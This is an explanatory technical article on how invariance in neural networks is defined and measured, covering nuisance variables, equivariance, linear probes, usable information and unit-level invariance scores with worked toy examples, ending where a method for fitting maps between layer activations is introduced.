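# Invariances Learned by Neural Networks: How They Are Defined, Detected and Measured

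## What it means for a network to be invariant to a speaker or a pose

A neural network is invariant to a property of its input if changing that property doesn't change the network's response. A speech recogniser that returns "yes" whether a child or an old man says "yes" is invariant to the speaker, at least for that word. An image classifier that returns "hand" for both a fist and an open palm is invariant to the hand's pose. Nearly every recognition task needs some invariance, because two utterances of a word never produce exactly the same sound wave, and an object rarely produces the same image on a camera sensor twice.

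Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch studied invariance in 1947, when they asked how a nervous system could recognise a chord in another key or a shape at another size. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) describes the two mechanisms they proposed. One combines responses over many transformed versions of the stimulus, and the other uses feedback to bring the stimulus into a standard form.

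The word "invariant" covers different situations. A network whose answers never depend on the speaker may have discarded the speaker's identity early on, or it may carry that identity through every layer in a form that the last step does not use. Someone with access to the activations in the later layers could work out who was talking in the second case, but not in the first.

### Classifiers, layers and nuisances

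A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the air pressure at each instant of a recording. A neural network computes the label in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the stage before, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The list that a layer produces is its representation of the input, and each number in the list is a unit. The last layer produces a score for each label, and the network returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a large set of examples correctly.

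A nuisance variable affects the input but carries no information about the label. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define this precisely using mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another. For example, learning how a fair coin landed gives one bit about that coin and zero bits about a second coin. A variable n that affects the input is a nuisance for the label y when I(y; n) = 0. Achille and Soatto also prove that, for any task with discrete labels, the input can be written as a function of the label and a single nuisance that is independent of the label. For a recorded word, this nuisance combines the speaker, the microphone, the room, the speed of talking and anything else that shaped the sound.

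The independence condition is strict enough to exclude some variables that seem like nuisances. Suppose one speaker in a collection of recordings mostly says "yes" and another mostly says "no". The speaker's identity then carries information about the word, so it isn't a nuisance in the formal sense, and a network can raise its accuracy by recognising voices.

### The task decides what is a nuisance

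Whether a hand's pose is a nuisance depends on the task. It is a nuisance if the task is to tell hands from feet, because a fist and a flat palm should both be classified as "hand". In finger-spelling, each letter has its own handshape, so a network that recognises the letters must use the pose as the label and treat the signer's identity as the nuisance.

*Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Recognition of Sign Language Handshapes* (Granero-Moya, del Corral Farrarós and colleagues, 2026) describes a handshape by five features: which fingers are selected, how far they bend, how far they spread, where the thumb is and what it touches. The direction the whole hand points is not one of them. A handshape recogniser therefore has to respond to one part of the pose, the arrangement of the fingers, and ignore another, the orientation of the hand.

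For *A HamNoSys-Guided Dataset and Baselines for Fine-Grained Isolated Handshape Recognition*, Sarkar, Patra and colleagues (2026) recorded fifteen students, who each formed 160 handshapes and held each one for ten seconds while slowly rotating the hand about two axes. ResNet-18, a standard image network, identified the handshape correctly in 84.72% of test images when the same people appeared in training and testing. Its average accuracy fell to 45.38% when the test person was absent from the training data.

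That drop overstates the effect of the signer. In the first test the researchers split the images at random, so frames from a single ten-second clip could appear in both the training and test sets, and the network could score well on near-copies of its training images. On a smaller set of 24 finger-spelled letters, the same comparison gave 99.94% and 87.40%, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the task and the data. Invariance to the signers in the training set does not automatically extend to other signers, so a claim of invariance should include the range of nuisance values over which it holds.

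A third task uses the same kind of photograph. *CLIP-HandID* (Baisa, Pallam and Jayavel, 2025) identifies people from pictures of their hands, for use in criminal investigations. The person is the label here, so a network perfectly invariant to the signer would be useless for this task. The paper's best model ranked the right person first for between 95.5% and 97.5% of query images, depending on the test set.

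### Two definitions of invariance

One definition concerns what happens to a single input. Write x for the input, g for a transformation such as a rotation by 20 degrees, and gx for the transformed input. A function f is invariant to a set of transformations if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every input x and every g in the set. The function f can be the whole network from input to label, in which case this is output invariance, but it can equally be one layer or one unit.

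This definition works well for rotations and shifts, which are easy to apply to an image, but less well for speakers, because no simple operation turns a recording of one person into the recording another person would have made. Achille and Soatto therefore use a statistical definition that needs no transformation: a representation z is invariant to a nuisance n if their mutual information, I(z; n), is zero. If n is the speaker, seeing z does not help anyone guess who is speaking. *Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) also requires statistical independence from nuisances such as subject identity, and adds that the representation must stay sensitive to meaningful changes.

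A network can meet one definition and fail the other. In the recordings where one speaker mostly says "yes", a perfect word recogniser gives the same output for a word whoever says it, so it meets the first definition. It fails the second because the word itself carries information about the speaker. The formal definition of a nuisance rules this case out, but real datasets often don't. A network can also meet the second definition and fail the first, as the worked example below shows.

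### Selectivity and equivariance

A classifier that outputs "yes" for every recording is perfectly invariant to the speaker by both definitions, but it is also invariant to the word. Invariance is useful only if the network still responds to what matters, a second requirement called selectivity.

In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) scored individual units as feature detectors. A face unit, for example, should respond strongly to a face, keep responding as the image rotates, and stay inactive when there is no face. Because a unit that is always active would appear very robust, they gave each unit its own threshold for counting as active, chosen so that random inputs would rarely cross it.

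An invariance can also cause trouble by being broader than intended. Pitts and McCulloch's idea of combining responses over transformed versions of an input can have this effect. For example, suppose the input is a strip of four pixels and the feature is the brightness of the first pixel. The average of that feature over all four circular shifts can't depend on the shift, because shifting the strip only reorders the terms of the average. But this average is just the strip's mean brightness, so the patterns 1100 and 1010 both give 0.5, although no shift turns one into the other. As Dehghani notes, averaging can discard information that isn't a nuisance for the task.

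Li and Wang (2023), in *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling*, describe object recognition geometrically. The images of one object, in every pose, position and size, form a curved surface in the space of possible images. Recognition requires keeping the surfaces of different objects apart, which is selectivity, while treating all points on one surface alike, which they call tolerance. These aims conflict because anything that shrinks differences within a surface may also shrink differences between surfaces.

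A layer can avoid much of this conflict by being equivariant instead. Its representation then changes with the input, but in a regular way. Rotating a triangle leaves its area the same and carries its centre along with it: the area is invariant, the centre equivariant. For a network layer, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, define equivariance as the existence of a linear operator M such that

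f(Tx) ≈ M f(x),

where T is the transformation of the input. Invariance, in their scheme, is the special case in which M leaves the representation (nearly) as it was. If M does change the representation but one can undo it, the layer has lost nothing. The early layers of an image network behave roughly like this when an object moves across the picture: the pattern of activity moves too, and a later stage remains free to use the position or drop it.

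### Two words and two speakers

A toy example with two words and two speakers illustrates the differences. The words are coded 0 and 1, as are the speakers. All four combinations are equally common, so the speaker is independent of the word and counts as a nuisance for the task of naming the word. Three networks, each with one internal layer, solve the task.

- In layer A only the word survives.
- Layer B holds two numbers, the word and the speaker, and the classifier on top reads the first.
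- Layer C holds one number, word + 0.3 × speaker, and the classifier returns word 1 if that number exceeds 0.5.

| Word | Speaker | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C | Label from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.3 | 1 |

All three networks are speaker-independent when judged by their labels, and no accuracy test could tell them apart. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) make the general point in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that models can support the same task equally well while discarding different nuisances.

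Network A is speaker-independent in every sense from this layer onward. The layer contains one bit about the word and zero bits about the speaker. (Achille and Soatto would call it minimal, because it keeps what the task needs and as little else as possible.)

Only the output of Network B is speaker-independent. Its layer contains a full bit of information about the speaker and is equivariant, because swapping the speaker leaves the first number unchanged and flips the second. The classifier gives the second number zero weight. We can see that directly in this small network, but in a real network with millions of weights, showing that a stored variable is unused requires changing the variable and checking whether the output changes.

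On clean inputs, network C gives a word the same label whoever says it, although its score moves by 0.3 when the speaker changes. If background noise adds a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the score, the error rate depends on the speaker. When speaker 0 says word 0, the score starts 0.5 below the threshold, and the label is wrong less than 1% of the time. When speaker 1 says the same word, the score starts only 0.2 below, and the label is wrong about 16% of the time. The same noise added to the classifier's input in network A or B would produce equal error rates for both speakers.

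In A, the network does not model the speaker. In B, it does if modelling means storing the speaker variable, but not if it means using that variable to compute an answer. In C, it models the speaker in both senses, although a table of its labels on clean recordings would not show this.

Toy layer B keeps the speaker in a unit of its own, but real layers often mix variables. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) gives an example with a background b and a foreground f, in which one unit holds 10b + f and a second holds −b + f. Both units change with the background, but adding ten times the second to the first gives 11f, which doesn't depend on b. An output can therefore be perfectly invariant to a variable even when every unit in the layer below changes with it.

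A unit can also satisfy the statistical definition of invariance and fail f(gx) = f(x) on every input. This happens in a layer D whose first unit is the word code and whose second is 1 when the word and speaker codes differ and 0 when they agree. The second unit is 1 half the time for each speaker, so it has zero mutual information with the speaker, yet every swap of speaker flips it. The first unit is also uninformative about the speaker on its own, but the two units together determine the speaker.

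### Linear probes, and why deeper can mean easier to read

In a real layer with thousands of units, nobody can find information about the speaker by inspection. The usual tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Researchers freeze the trained network, run many inputs through it, record the representation at some layer, and train a separate classifier to predict a chosen variable from a weighted sum of the recorded numbers. The probe does not affect the network; Alain and Bengio compare it to a thermometer. They mostly probed for the labels the network was trained to predict, but pointed out that the same method works for any factor, so researchers can probe a word recogniser for the speaker.

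Researchers still routinely use this method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trains one probe per layer of a language model to find where the carries and result digits of a sum become readable, and treats accuracy at or near 100% as the sign that a layer represents them clearly.

On layer A, a speaker probe does no better than chance. On layer B, it succeeds completely by putting all its weight on the second number. Layer C's four values, in increasing order, belong to speakers 0, 1, 0 and 1, so no single cut separates the speakers, and a linear fit accounts for only about 8% of the variation in speaker. Layer C still contains the full bit of information about the speaker, but its value changes much more with the word than with the speaker. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells*, a study of the visual cortex, states the general condition that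 a weighted sum can recover a feature only if the responses vary with that feature and tolerate changes in other variables.

A linear probe cannot recover the speaker from layer D. It would have to output 1 when exactly one of the two numbers is 1, and 0 otherwise, a function known as exclusive or (XOR). The probe multiplies the two numbers by weights w₁ and w₂ and outputs 1 when the sum reaches a threshold θ. Outputting 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ, and outputting 0 on (0, 0) requires θ > 0. Then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, so the probe also outputs 1 on (1, 1), where it should output 0. A probe trained in the standard way to output probabilities gives each speaker a probability of 0.5 on every input.

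If another layer computes the exclusive or and passes it on with the two original numbers, a probe on that layer identifies the speaker perfectly. Li and Wang observe that, for the same function, the extra dimension allows a plane to separate the classes.

This is consistent with the data processing inequality, by which a layer computed from the layer before it cannot contain more information about the speaker than that earlier layer did. Anyone holding the earlier layer's numbers could compute the later layer's numbers from them, and so could already make any guess that the later numbers allow. (Where connections skip over layers, as in the ResNet family, the chain of computation runs from block to block, as Achille and Soatto note.) The extra layer put the information already present about the speaker into a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

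Alain and Bengio illustrated the distinction with a picture of a lion next to a printout of an image file as raw hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person notice the lion in time to run. They also tested ResNet-50, an image network trained to sort photographs into categories. All the information about the category was in the raw pixels, but a probe for the category was wrong 99% of the time on them. Its error fell to 94% after the first block and 31% after the sixteenth, with one tiny rise along the way.

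Such improvements don't always come from training. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw probe error fall from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random. A probe result is therefore more informative when compared with the result for an untrained network of the same design.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of how easily a variable can be read from a representation by a given family of predictors, such as all linear ones. The usable information that the representation holds about the variable is how much it lowers the best average prediction loss within that family, compared with predicting from no input. This equals mutual information if the family contains every possible predictor, but it can be far smaller if the family is restricted. For example, an encrypted message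 has high mutual information with its sender's plans but almost no usable information about them for a reader without the key. Decrypting the message creates usable information, and a network layer can also create it. In layer D, the mutual information with the speaker is one bit, but the linearly usable information is zero.

Neuroscientists make the same two measurements. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* uses mutual information to estimate how much single neurons convey about an object's identity across changes in its appearance, and linear decoders to find how much of that information can be read out linearly.

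A probe score therefore depends on the probe as well as on the layer, and Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, report that researchers disagree about which probe to use. Some want the simplest possible probe, so that a success can be attributed to the representation. Others want the most powerful probe available, because a weak one underestimates what the layer contains. The choice depends on the question. A linear probe's failure is weak evidence that the speaker is gone from a layer, since a linear probe would also fail on layer D. But a linear probe is the right way to show that a later layer could recover the speaker with a single weighted sum. Neither kind of probe shows whether the network uses the information it stores. For example, a speaker probe on layer B scores 100%, although the classifier above that layer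 does not use the speaker information.

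## Measuring invariance in outputs and single units

A more direct test of invariance than a linear probe is to change only the nuisance in an input, measure how much the network's response changes, and average the difference over many inputs. The researcher must choose which response to record, which changes to apply and how to quantify the difference. These choices can affect which of two networks looks more invariant.

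### How far the predictions move

The simplest output measure is how often the predicted label changes. It would have missed the speaker's effect in toy network C, where only the score changed.

Comparing probabilities gives a finer measure. The softmax function turns a classifier's scores for the labels, known as logits, into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the probabilities are p before the change and q after it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

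D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where the sum runs over the labels. It is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, average this divergence over inputs x and over changed versions x′, which they draw at random from a distribution T of nuisance transformations:

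expected KL divergence = E[ D( P(·|x) ‖ P(·|x′) ) ].

A fully invariant classifier scores 0. They used the measure to show that networks are less invariant on classes with few training examples.

Suppose a classifier gives two labels the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and (0.6, 0.4) after the image rotates. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23 nats. The predicted label is the same both times, so accuracy would not change. Going from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) flips the predicted label, but the divergence is less than 0.001 nats. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, so going from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.31 nats instead of 0.23.

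Logits can change a lot with little effect on the KL divergence. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a network that is already almost certain can become more certain with hardly any effect on them. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, therefore also measured half the squared distance between the logits before and after rotating the input. They trained small networks on handwritten digits in four orientations a quarter turn apart. Some networks had rotation invariance built into their first layer. Others had to learn it from randomly rotated training examples (data augmentation).

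The two kinds of network were almost equally accurate, at 94.6% and 94.0%. The built-in networks had a logit error of zero, while the augmented ones had a logit error of 98.6, although their KL divergence was fairly low. Moskalev and colleagues also compared saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affected the answer. After they turned the maps back to a common orientation, the similarity was 1.00 for the built-in networks and 0.17 for the augmented ones. They conclude that the augmented networks had learned separate features for each orientation and were not genuinely invariant. That may not matter to someone who only needs the label, for whom the KL divergence is more relevant.

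### Separating invariance from accuracy

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, wanted to measure invariance directly instead of inferring it from accuracy. Their measures apply to a group of transformations, meaning a set whose members can be combined and undone, such as the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. For each input they average the network's response over the whole group, then see how far the individual responses lie from that average:

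score = (1 / |D||G|) Σₓ Σ_g m( f(gx), f̂(x) ),

where D is the set of test inputs, G is the group, f̂(x) is the average response and m is a distance. Lower scores mean more invariance. The correct label appears nowhere in the formula, so a network can be wrong about every image and still get a perfect score.

They apply the formula at different places in the network. At the output, m is the KL divergence. If the example above came from a mirror flip, the group would have two members, the average would be (0.75, 0.25) and the score would be 0.063 nats, not 0.23. Scores from the two formulas are therefore not comparable.

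In the last layer before the classifier, m is the ordinary distance between representations. Multiplying every unit in that layer by 10 and dividing the classifier's weights by 10 makes all these distances ten times larger without changing the predictions. Kvinge and colleagues remove this effect from the score by dividing by the average distance between the representations of different images.

A separate version of the score, for earlier layers, measures equivariance. Each channel in a convolutional layer is a map of where some feature occurs in the image, and the score measures how closely each map rotates with the image.

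The researchers compared ordinary convolutional networks trained on rotated digits with networks built to be equivariant to 45-degree rotations. All exceeded 98% accuracy. In the early layers, the networks with built-in equivariance were much more equivariant, and the ordinary networks' equivariance did not improve during training. Near the output, the gap was smaller, and the ordinary networks became more invariant during training. They seem to have become invariant mostly in their final layers, by some means other than equivariance.

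The channel score assumes that a rotation turns each channel's map in place. A network could instead pass activity from one channel to another, such as from a vertical-edge detector to a horizontal-edge detector. Kvinge and colleagues looked for signs of this in another network, AlexNet, by searching for filters that were rotated copies of others. Augmentation did not produce any, though they call the search preliminary.

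The ranking reversed when they replaced ordinary distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two representations and ignores their lengths. The ordinary networks then came out as more invariant than the built-in ones. Without the division by the average between different images, the built-in networks were ahead again. This is probably because the built-in networks hold the rotated versions of one image closer together, while the ordinary networks spread different images further apart. Both effects help a classifier, but only holding the rotated versions together is invariance in the sense of f(gx) = f(x).

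A network's outputs can score high on invariance even when it hasn't been trained. Networks with random weights had far more invariant predictions than either kind of trained network, but their layer before the classifier was far less invariant. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network's predictions hardly change with the input. The thesis *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this problem by measuring a network's sensitivity to a label-preserving transformation relative to its sensitivity to generic changes, so that low sensitivity to all changes doesn't count as invariance.

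The same ambiguity affects tests on unfamiliar images. Moskalev and colleagues found that the KL error of augmented networks rose quickly as pictures of clothing were blended into the digits. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) instead measures the scaled variance of the output across all transformed copies of an input. It reports little increase in this variance when two-layer networks trained on digits were tested on a completely different dataset. The networks and the measures both differ, so the results don't strictly conflict. A low score far from the training data may also mean only that the network responds weakly there.

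### The firing-rate score

Output measures cannot show where in a network an invariance arises. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed their score for single units in 2009, when researchers often trained networks layer by layer without labels and had few ways to judge the result other than putting a classifier on top.

The researchers set each unit's threshold so that the unit fires, or passes the threshold, on 1% of randomly drawn inputs. That share is the global firing rate, G. Some units signal their feature with low values, so the researchers may flip the sign of a unit and keep whichever version scores higher. They then find the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, transform each of them by a range of small amounts, and record the share of transformed versions on which the unit fires. This is the local firing rate, L. The unit's score is

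S = L / G.

A unit that fires on 23% of the transformed inputs scores 0.23/0.01 = 23. A unit that fires on all of them scores 100, the highest possible score at this threshold. A unit scores 1 if it fires as often on transformed versions of the inputs that activate it most strongly as it does on random inputs. No threshold can make a unit with a constant value fire 1% of the time. If such a unit always fires, L and G are both 1, so it also scores 1.

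A network's score is the average score of the top-scoring units in its deepest layer, for example the top 20%. Goodfellow and colleagues discard the rest because a good representation might use some units for an object's identity, others for its position and others for its orientation. The orientation units should change when the object turns, so averaging over all units would lower the network's score for having them.

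The researchers tested with gratings, which are synthetic striped patterns whose position and orientation they could vary exactly, and with natural videos. The videos, filmed at sixty frames per second, included changes that are hard to synthesise, such as an object turning in depth. The transformed versions of a video patch were the patches at the same place up to five frames earlier or later, about a twelfth of a second in each direction.

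Across 378 single-layer networks, the video scores for translation agreed well with the scores for shifted gratings. The agreement was weaker for rotation in the image plane. The researchers filmed the rotation clips by turning the camera by hand, which added other small movements.

They first tested stacked autoencoders, in which each layer learns to reproduce its own input. Going from one layer to three raised the score by a small but statistically significant amount across 100 retrained copies at each depth. The deeper networks lost a little invariance to translation and gained more invariance to rotation. Other training choices mattered more than depth. In a single layer, penalties on large weights and on frequent activity raised the best score from 25.88 to 32.41.

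The gains were much larger in a convolutional deep belief network, which applies the same detectors at many positions and combines neighbouring responses:

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gratings, position | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Gratings, orientation | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, translation | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, 3-D rotation | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The network's design builds in some tolerance of small shifts, so the translation results mainly confirm that the score works. The 80% rise for 3-D rotation is more interesting, because nothing in the design addresses rotation in depth. But some of the rise may come from the size of the patches that units respond to. Second-layer units respond to patches of 31 by 31 pixels, compared with 11 by 11 in the first layer, so the same movement displaces a smaller part of their input.

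### Variance-based scores

A threshold discards information because a unit that drops from far above it to just above it still counts as firing. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, also object that the 1% figure is unjustified and that there is no rule for how large the top-scoring share should be. They use the unit's raw values instead. The transformation variance is the variance of these values over all transformations of one input, averaged over inputs. The sample variance is their variance over all inputs under one transformation, averaged over transformations. The score is the transformation variance divided by the sample variance.

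For example, a unit might respond to a picture of a cat with 4, 5 and 6 at three rotations, and to a picture of a ship with 10, 11 and 12. The variance over rotations is 1 for both pictures. The variance between the pictures is 18 at every rotation, so the score is 1/18, or about 0.06.

A ratio of 0 means the unit is exactly invariant. A ratio below 1 means it varies less with the transformation than with the choice of input, and a ratio above 1 means it varies more. A dead unit, which never changes, would give zero divided by zero, so Quiroga and colleagues set its ratio to 1 by convention to avoid counting it as invariant.

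*Measuring (in)variances in Convolutional Networks*, a 2019 paper by Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, reports scores for an earlier version of the measure. For a ResNet trained on small photographs, the average score was 0.54 with rotated training images and 0.82 without them. On handwritten digits, the difference was much smaller, 0.70 against 0.74.

The researchers also computed the score within each class, so that the sample variance covered only different examples of the same digit. For a simple convolutional network trained on rotated digits, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.92. On this measure, rotating a handwritten 4 changed a typical unit almost as much as replacing it with a different handwritten 4. The network was still about 99% accurate, so high accuracy on rotated digits does not require most units to be insensitive to rotation.

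In the 2023 work, Quiroga and colleagues trained networks with increasingly wide ranges of transformations and checked whether each measure detected the resulting increase in invariance. Theirs detected it, but the 2009 score did not and often showed less invariance in the augmented networks.

That is weaker evidence against the older score than it looks, because they tested an altered version of it. To save memory, they estimated the threshold from a normal distribution, and their formula as printed gives the value that 1% of responses fall below instead of the value that 1% exceed. They also defined the local firing rate as an average over the whole dataset, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues used only inputs that activate the unit almost as strongly as possible. Without that restriction, the ratio no longer measures whether a unit keeps responding to the feature it detects.

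### Specialised units and averages

Any average over units can hide specialists. In a layer of 100 units, suppose 20 have a firing-rate score of 50 and the other 80 have a score of 1. The layer's average is 10.8, which is lower than that of a layer whose 100 units all score 12. If only the top 20% of units count, the first layer scores 50 and the second still scores 12. Choosing the percentage to count amounts to guessing how many units should specialise, and the right number may differ from one transformation to another.

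In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks to name both an object and the direction it was viewed from, so viewpoint was a nuisance variable only for the first task. They sorted the units by preferred category, meaning the category with the highest average activity on a scale from 0 to 1. If that average is a, and the average for all other categories is b, the unit's selectivity is (a − b)/(a + b). Its invariance to viewpoint is 1 minus the difference between its highest and lowest activity across viewpoints of the preferred category.

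Suppose a unit's activity for its preferred car averages 0.8 and ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 over the viewpoints, while its average for other cars is 0.2. Its selectivity is 0.6 and its invariance is 0.8. Madan and colleagues combine the two scores with a geometric mean, √(0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69. A unit that is equally active for everything has an invariance of 1 but a selectivity of 0, so its combined score is 0.

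They also compute each unit's selectivity for viewpoint, and class it as a category unit or a viewpoint unit according to which selectivity is higher. A viewpoint unit's invariance score measures how little its response changes with category, rather than with viewpoint. Higher scores were associated with better accuracy on pairings of object and viewpoint that the network had not seen in training.

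All these scores measure each unit separately. Two units together may reveal a variable that no single unit reveals, as in toy layer D, which is why other scores cover a whole layer.

### The size and realism of the change

The same network can score well or badly depending on how large the changes are. In 2016, Fawzi and Frossard, in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, applied random combinations of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing to handwritten digits and averaged the probability that a classifier gave to the correct label. One small network scored 0.90 for mild transformations, 0.76 for medium ones and 0.30 for severe ones. (The measure mixes invariance with accuracy: a network that confidently reads every version of a 2 as a 7 would score close to zero on it, although its answer never moves.)

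A network with a high average score can still fail badly on some transformations. The best network in that experiment scored 0.96 for mild transformations, but Fawzi and Frossard then searched for transformations that lowered its confidence and found small ones that made it read a 2 as a 7, an 8 or a 3. People could easily identify the same images.

Invariance scores also depend on how realistic the test inputs are. The second layer of the 2009 convolutional network scored 95.3 when gratings changed position and 23.0 on videos of translation, though both tests involve movement across the image. The sizes of the shifts also differed, so the gap isn't due to realism alone, but a score from simple synthetic patterns is a poor guide to invariance in natural scenes.

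Testing a fixed list of transformations, such as rotations, may also miss other changes that a unit tolerates. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that differ as much as possible from the image that activates a unit most strongly, while keeping the unit's response close to its original level. These images differed more from the original, pixel by pixel, than rotated, shifted or rescaled copies did, and they preserved the response better.

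### Changing the speaker or the pose and nothing else

The procedure depends on changing one nuisance alone, which is hard even for rotation. Turning a 6 upside down produces a 9, so both Moskalev and colleagues and Kvinge and colleagues left the digit 9 out of their rotation tests. Turning a square picture by 45 degrees also moves its corners, and a network might respond to that instead of to the object's rotation. Kvinge and colleagues masked everything outside a central circle to prevent this. Their measures also require a known group of transformations, which excludes changes such as a new background.

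Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody knows the distribution of nuisances for most real datasets. They made their own test sets by rotating handwritten Japanese characters, changing the brightness of the background, or thickening and thinning the strokes.

An object's pose in three dimensions is harder to change, because a photograph of the front of a car doesn't show the back. One solution is to control the camera. Madan and colleagues used an existing set of photographs of toy vehicles, taken on a turntable from 30 angles. They also rendered 15,000 street scenes by computer, which let them set the car model, viewpoint and lighting independently. Rendering gives the cleanest control, but it means testing the network on images that are not photographs.

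One way to test whether a speech representation is invariant to the speaker is to record different people saying the same sentence. *Content is What Remains* (2026) aligns such recordings in time and divides the average distance between representations of the same sentence by the average distance between representations of different sentences. A low ratio means that the words affect the representation much more than the speaker does. The alignment removes differences in timing, but speakers also differ in emphasis and accent, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of how their voices sound.

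Researchers can also synthesise the change with voice conversion, which makes a recording sound like another person while keeping the words. Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, used it on classifiers that distinguish genuine speech from synthetic speech. For each of two detectors, they converted 500 genuine recordings and measured how far the detector's score moved. Half were recordings they had predicted would be sensitive to the speaker. The scores for that half moved 19 times as much as the scores for the other half with one detector, and 31 times as much with the other.

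The conversion changes more than a nuisance variable, though. It makes the recording synthetic, so the right answer arguably changes from "genuine" to "synthetic", and a good detector's score should change too. Comparing two groups that went through the same conversion controls for part of this. But recordings predicted to be sensitive tend to be near the detector's decision boundary, where any disturbance has a larger effect on the score. The experiment therefore doesn't separate sensitivity to the speaker from sensitivity to traces of the conversion software.

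## Telling lost information from rearranged information in a layer

The simplest measure for a whole layer is the distance between its representations of an image before and after a transformation. Zöllner, Motiwala and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space*, applied it to seven image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They flipped, cropped and recoloured microscope images of colon tissue, then compared how far the representation moved with the average distance between representations of unrelated images. Every transformation moved the representation, but by less than that average. Colour changes had a larger effect than flips and crops.

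These distances rank the transformations by the size of their effect, but they don't show whether the layer still holds the same information in another arrangement. A filter on a four-pixel image illustrates the problem. Let the top row of the image be a, b and the bottom row c, d, and let the filter subtract the left side from the right to detect vertical edges:

e = (b + d) − (a + c).

Turning the image by 180 degrees changes the output from e to −e. Although this is as far from e as a number of the same size can be, reversing the sign recovers e exactly. Turning the image clockwise by 90 degrees gives (a + b) − (c + d), the difference between the original top and bottom rows, which can't be worked out from e. For example, an all-black image and an image with only the top row white both have e = 0, but after the quarter turn their outputs are 0 and 2 (counting black as 0 and white as 1).

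The rotation loses no information, because all four pixels are still there. The filter always discards differences between the top and bottom of its input, so a quarter turn changes which information about the scene it discards. In this sense, a layer loses information under a transformation if its representation of the original image doesn't determine its representation of the transformed image, or the reverse.

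### Undoing an expected rearrangement

If researchers know how a layer's activations should move when the input changes, they can move them back before comparing. *What DINO saw* (2026) does this with DINOv2, an image network trained without labels that computes a representation for each patch of a picture. The test rotates the picture by 90 degrees, rotates the grid of patch representations back, and uses a linear probe to label the object in each patch. Rotation reduced the overlap between the predicted and true object regions from 0.762 to 0.456. Shifting the picture sideways, with the part that leaves one edge returning at the other, reduced it only to 0.760.

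The drop in the probe's accuracy after rotation has two possible explanations. The patches may no longer carry the object's category, or they may carry it in different units from the ones the probe learned to use on upright pictures. Turning the grid back corrects the positions of the patches but doesn't correct for a change of units within each patch. The channel score of Kvinge and colleagues also assumes that the information stays in the same units.

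There are also theoretical reasons to expect rearrangements among the units. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a whole network is equivariant, each of its layers is equivariant under some transformation of that layer's units, excluding units that don't contribute to the computation. The proof assumes that the weights are identifiable, meaning that any two settings that compute the same function differ only by symmetries such as reordering the units. It does not determine which transformation a given layer will have.

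In small networks trained to treat mirror images alike, many first-layer filters had a mirrored partner, so mirroring the picture swaps the two partners' activity, rearranging it across channels. However, the theorem may not hold for every common network. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) showed that an equivariant network need not have equivariant layers if it uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Whether deep ReLU networks have identifiable weights is still largely an open problem.

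### Fitting a map from old activations to new

Instead of assuming a rearrangement, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, estimated it from data. For a layer f and a transformation g, they looked for a matrix A and a vector b such that

f(gx) ≈ A f(x) + b

for every image x. The same A and b must work for all images, so they have to capture a general rule about the transformation.

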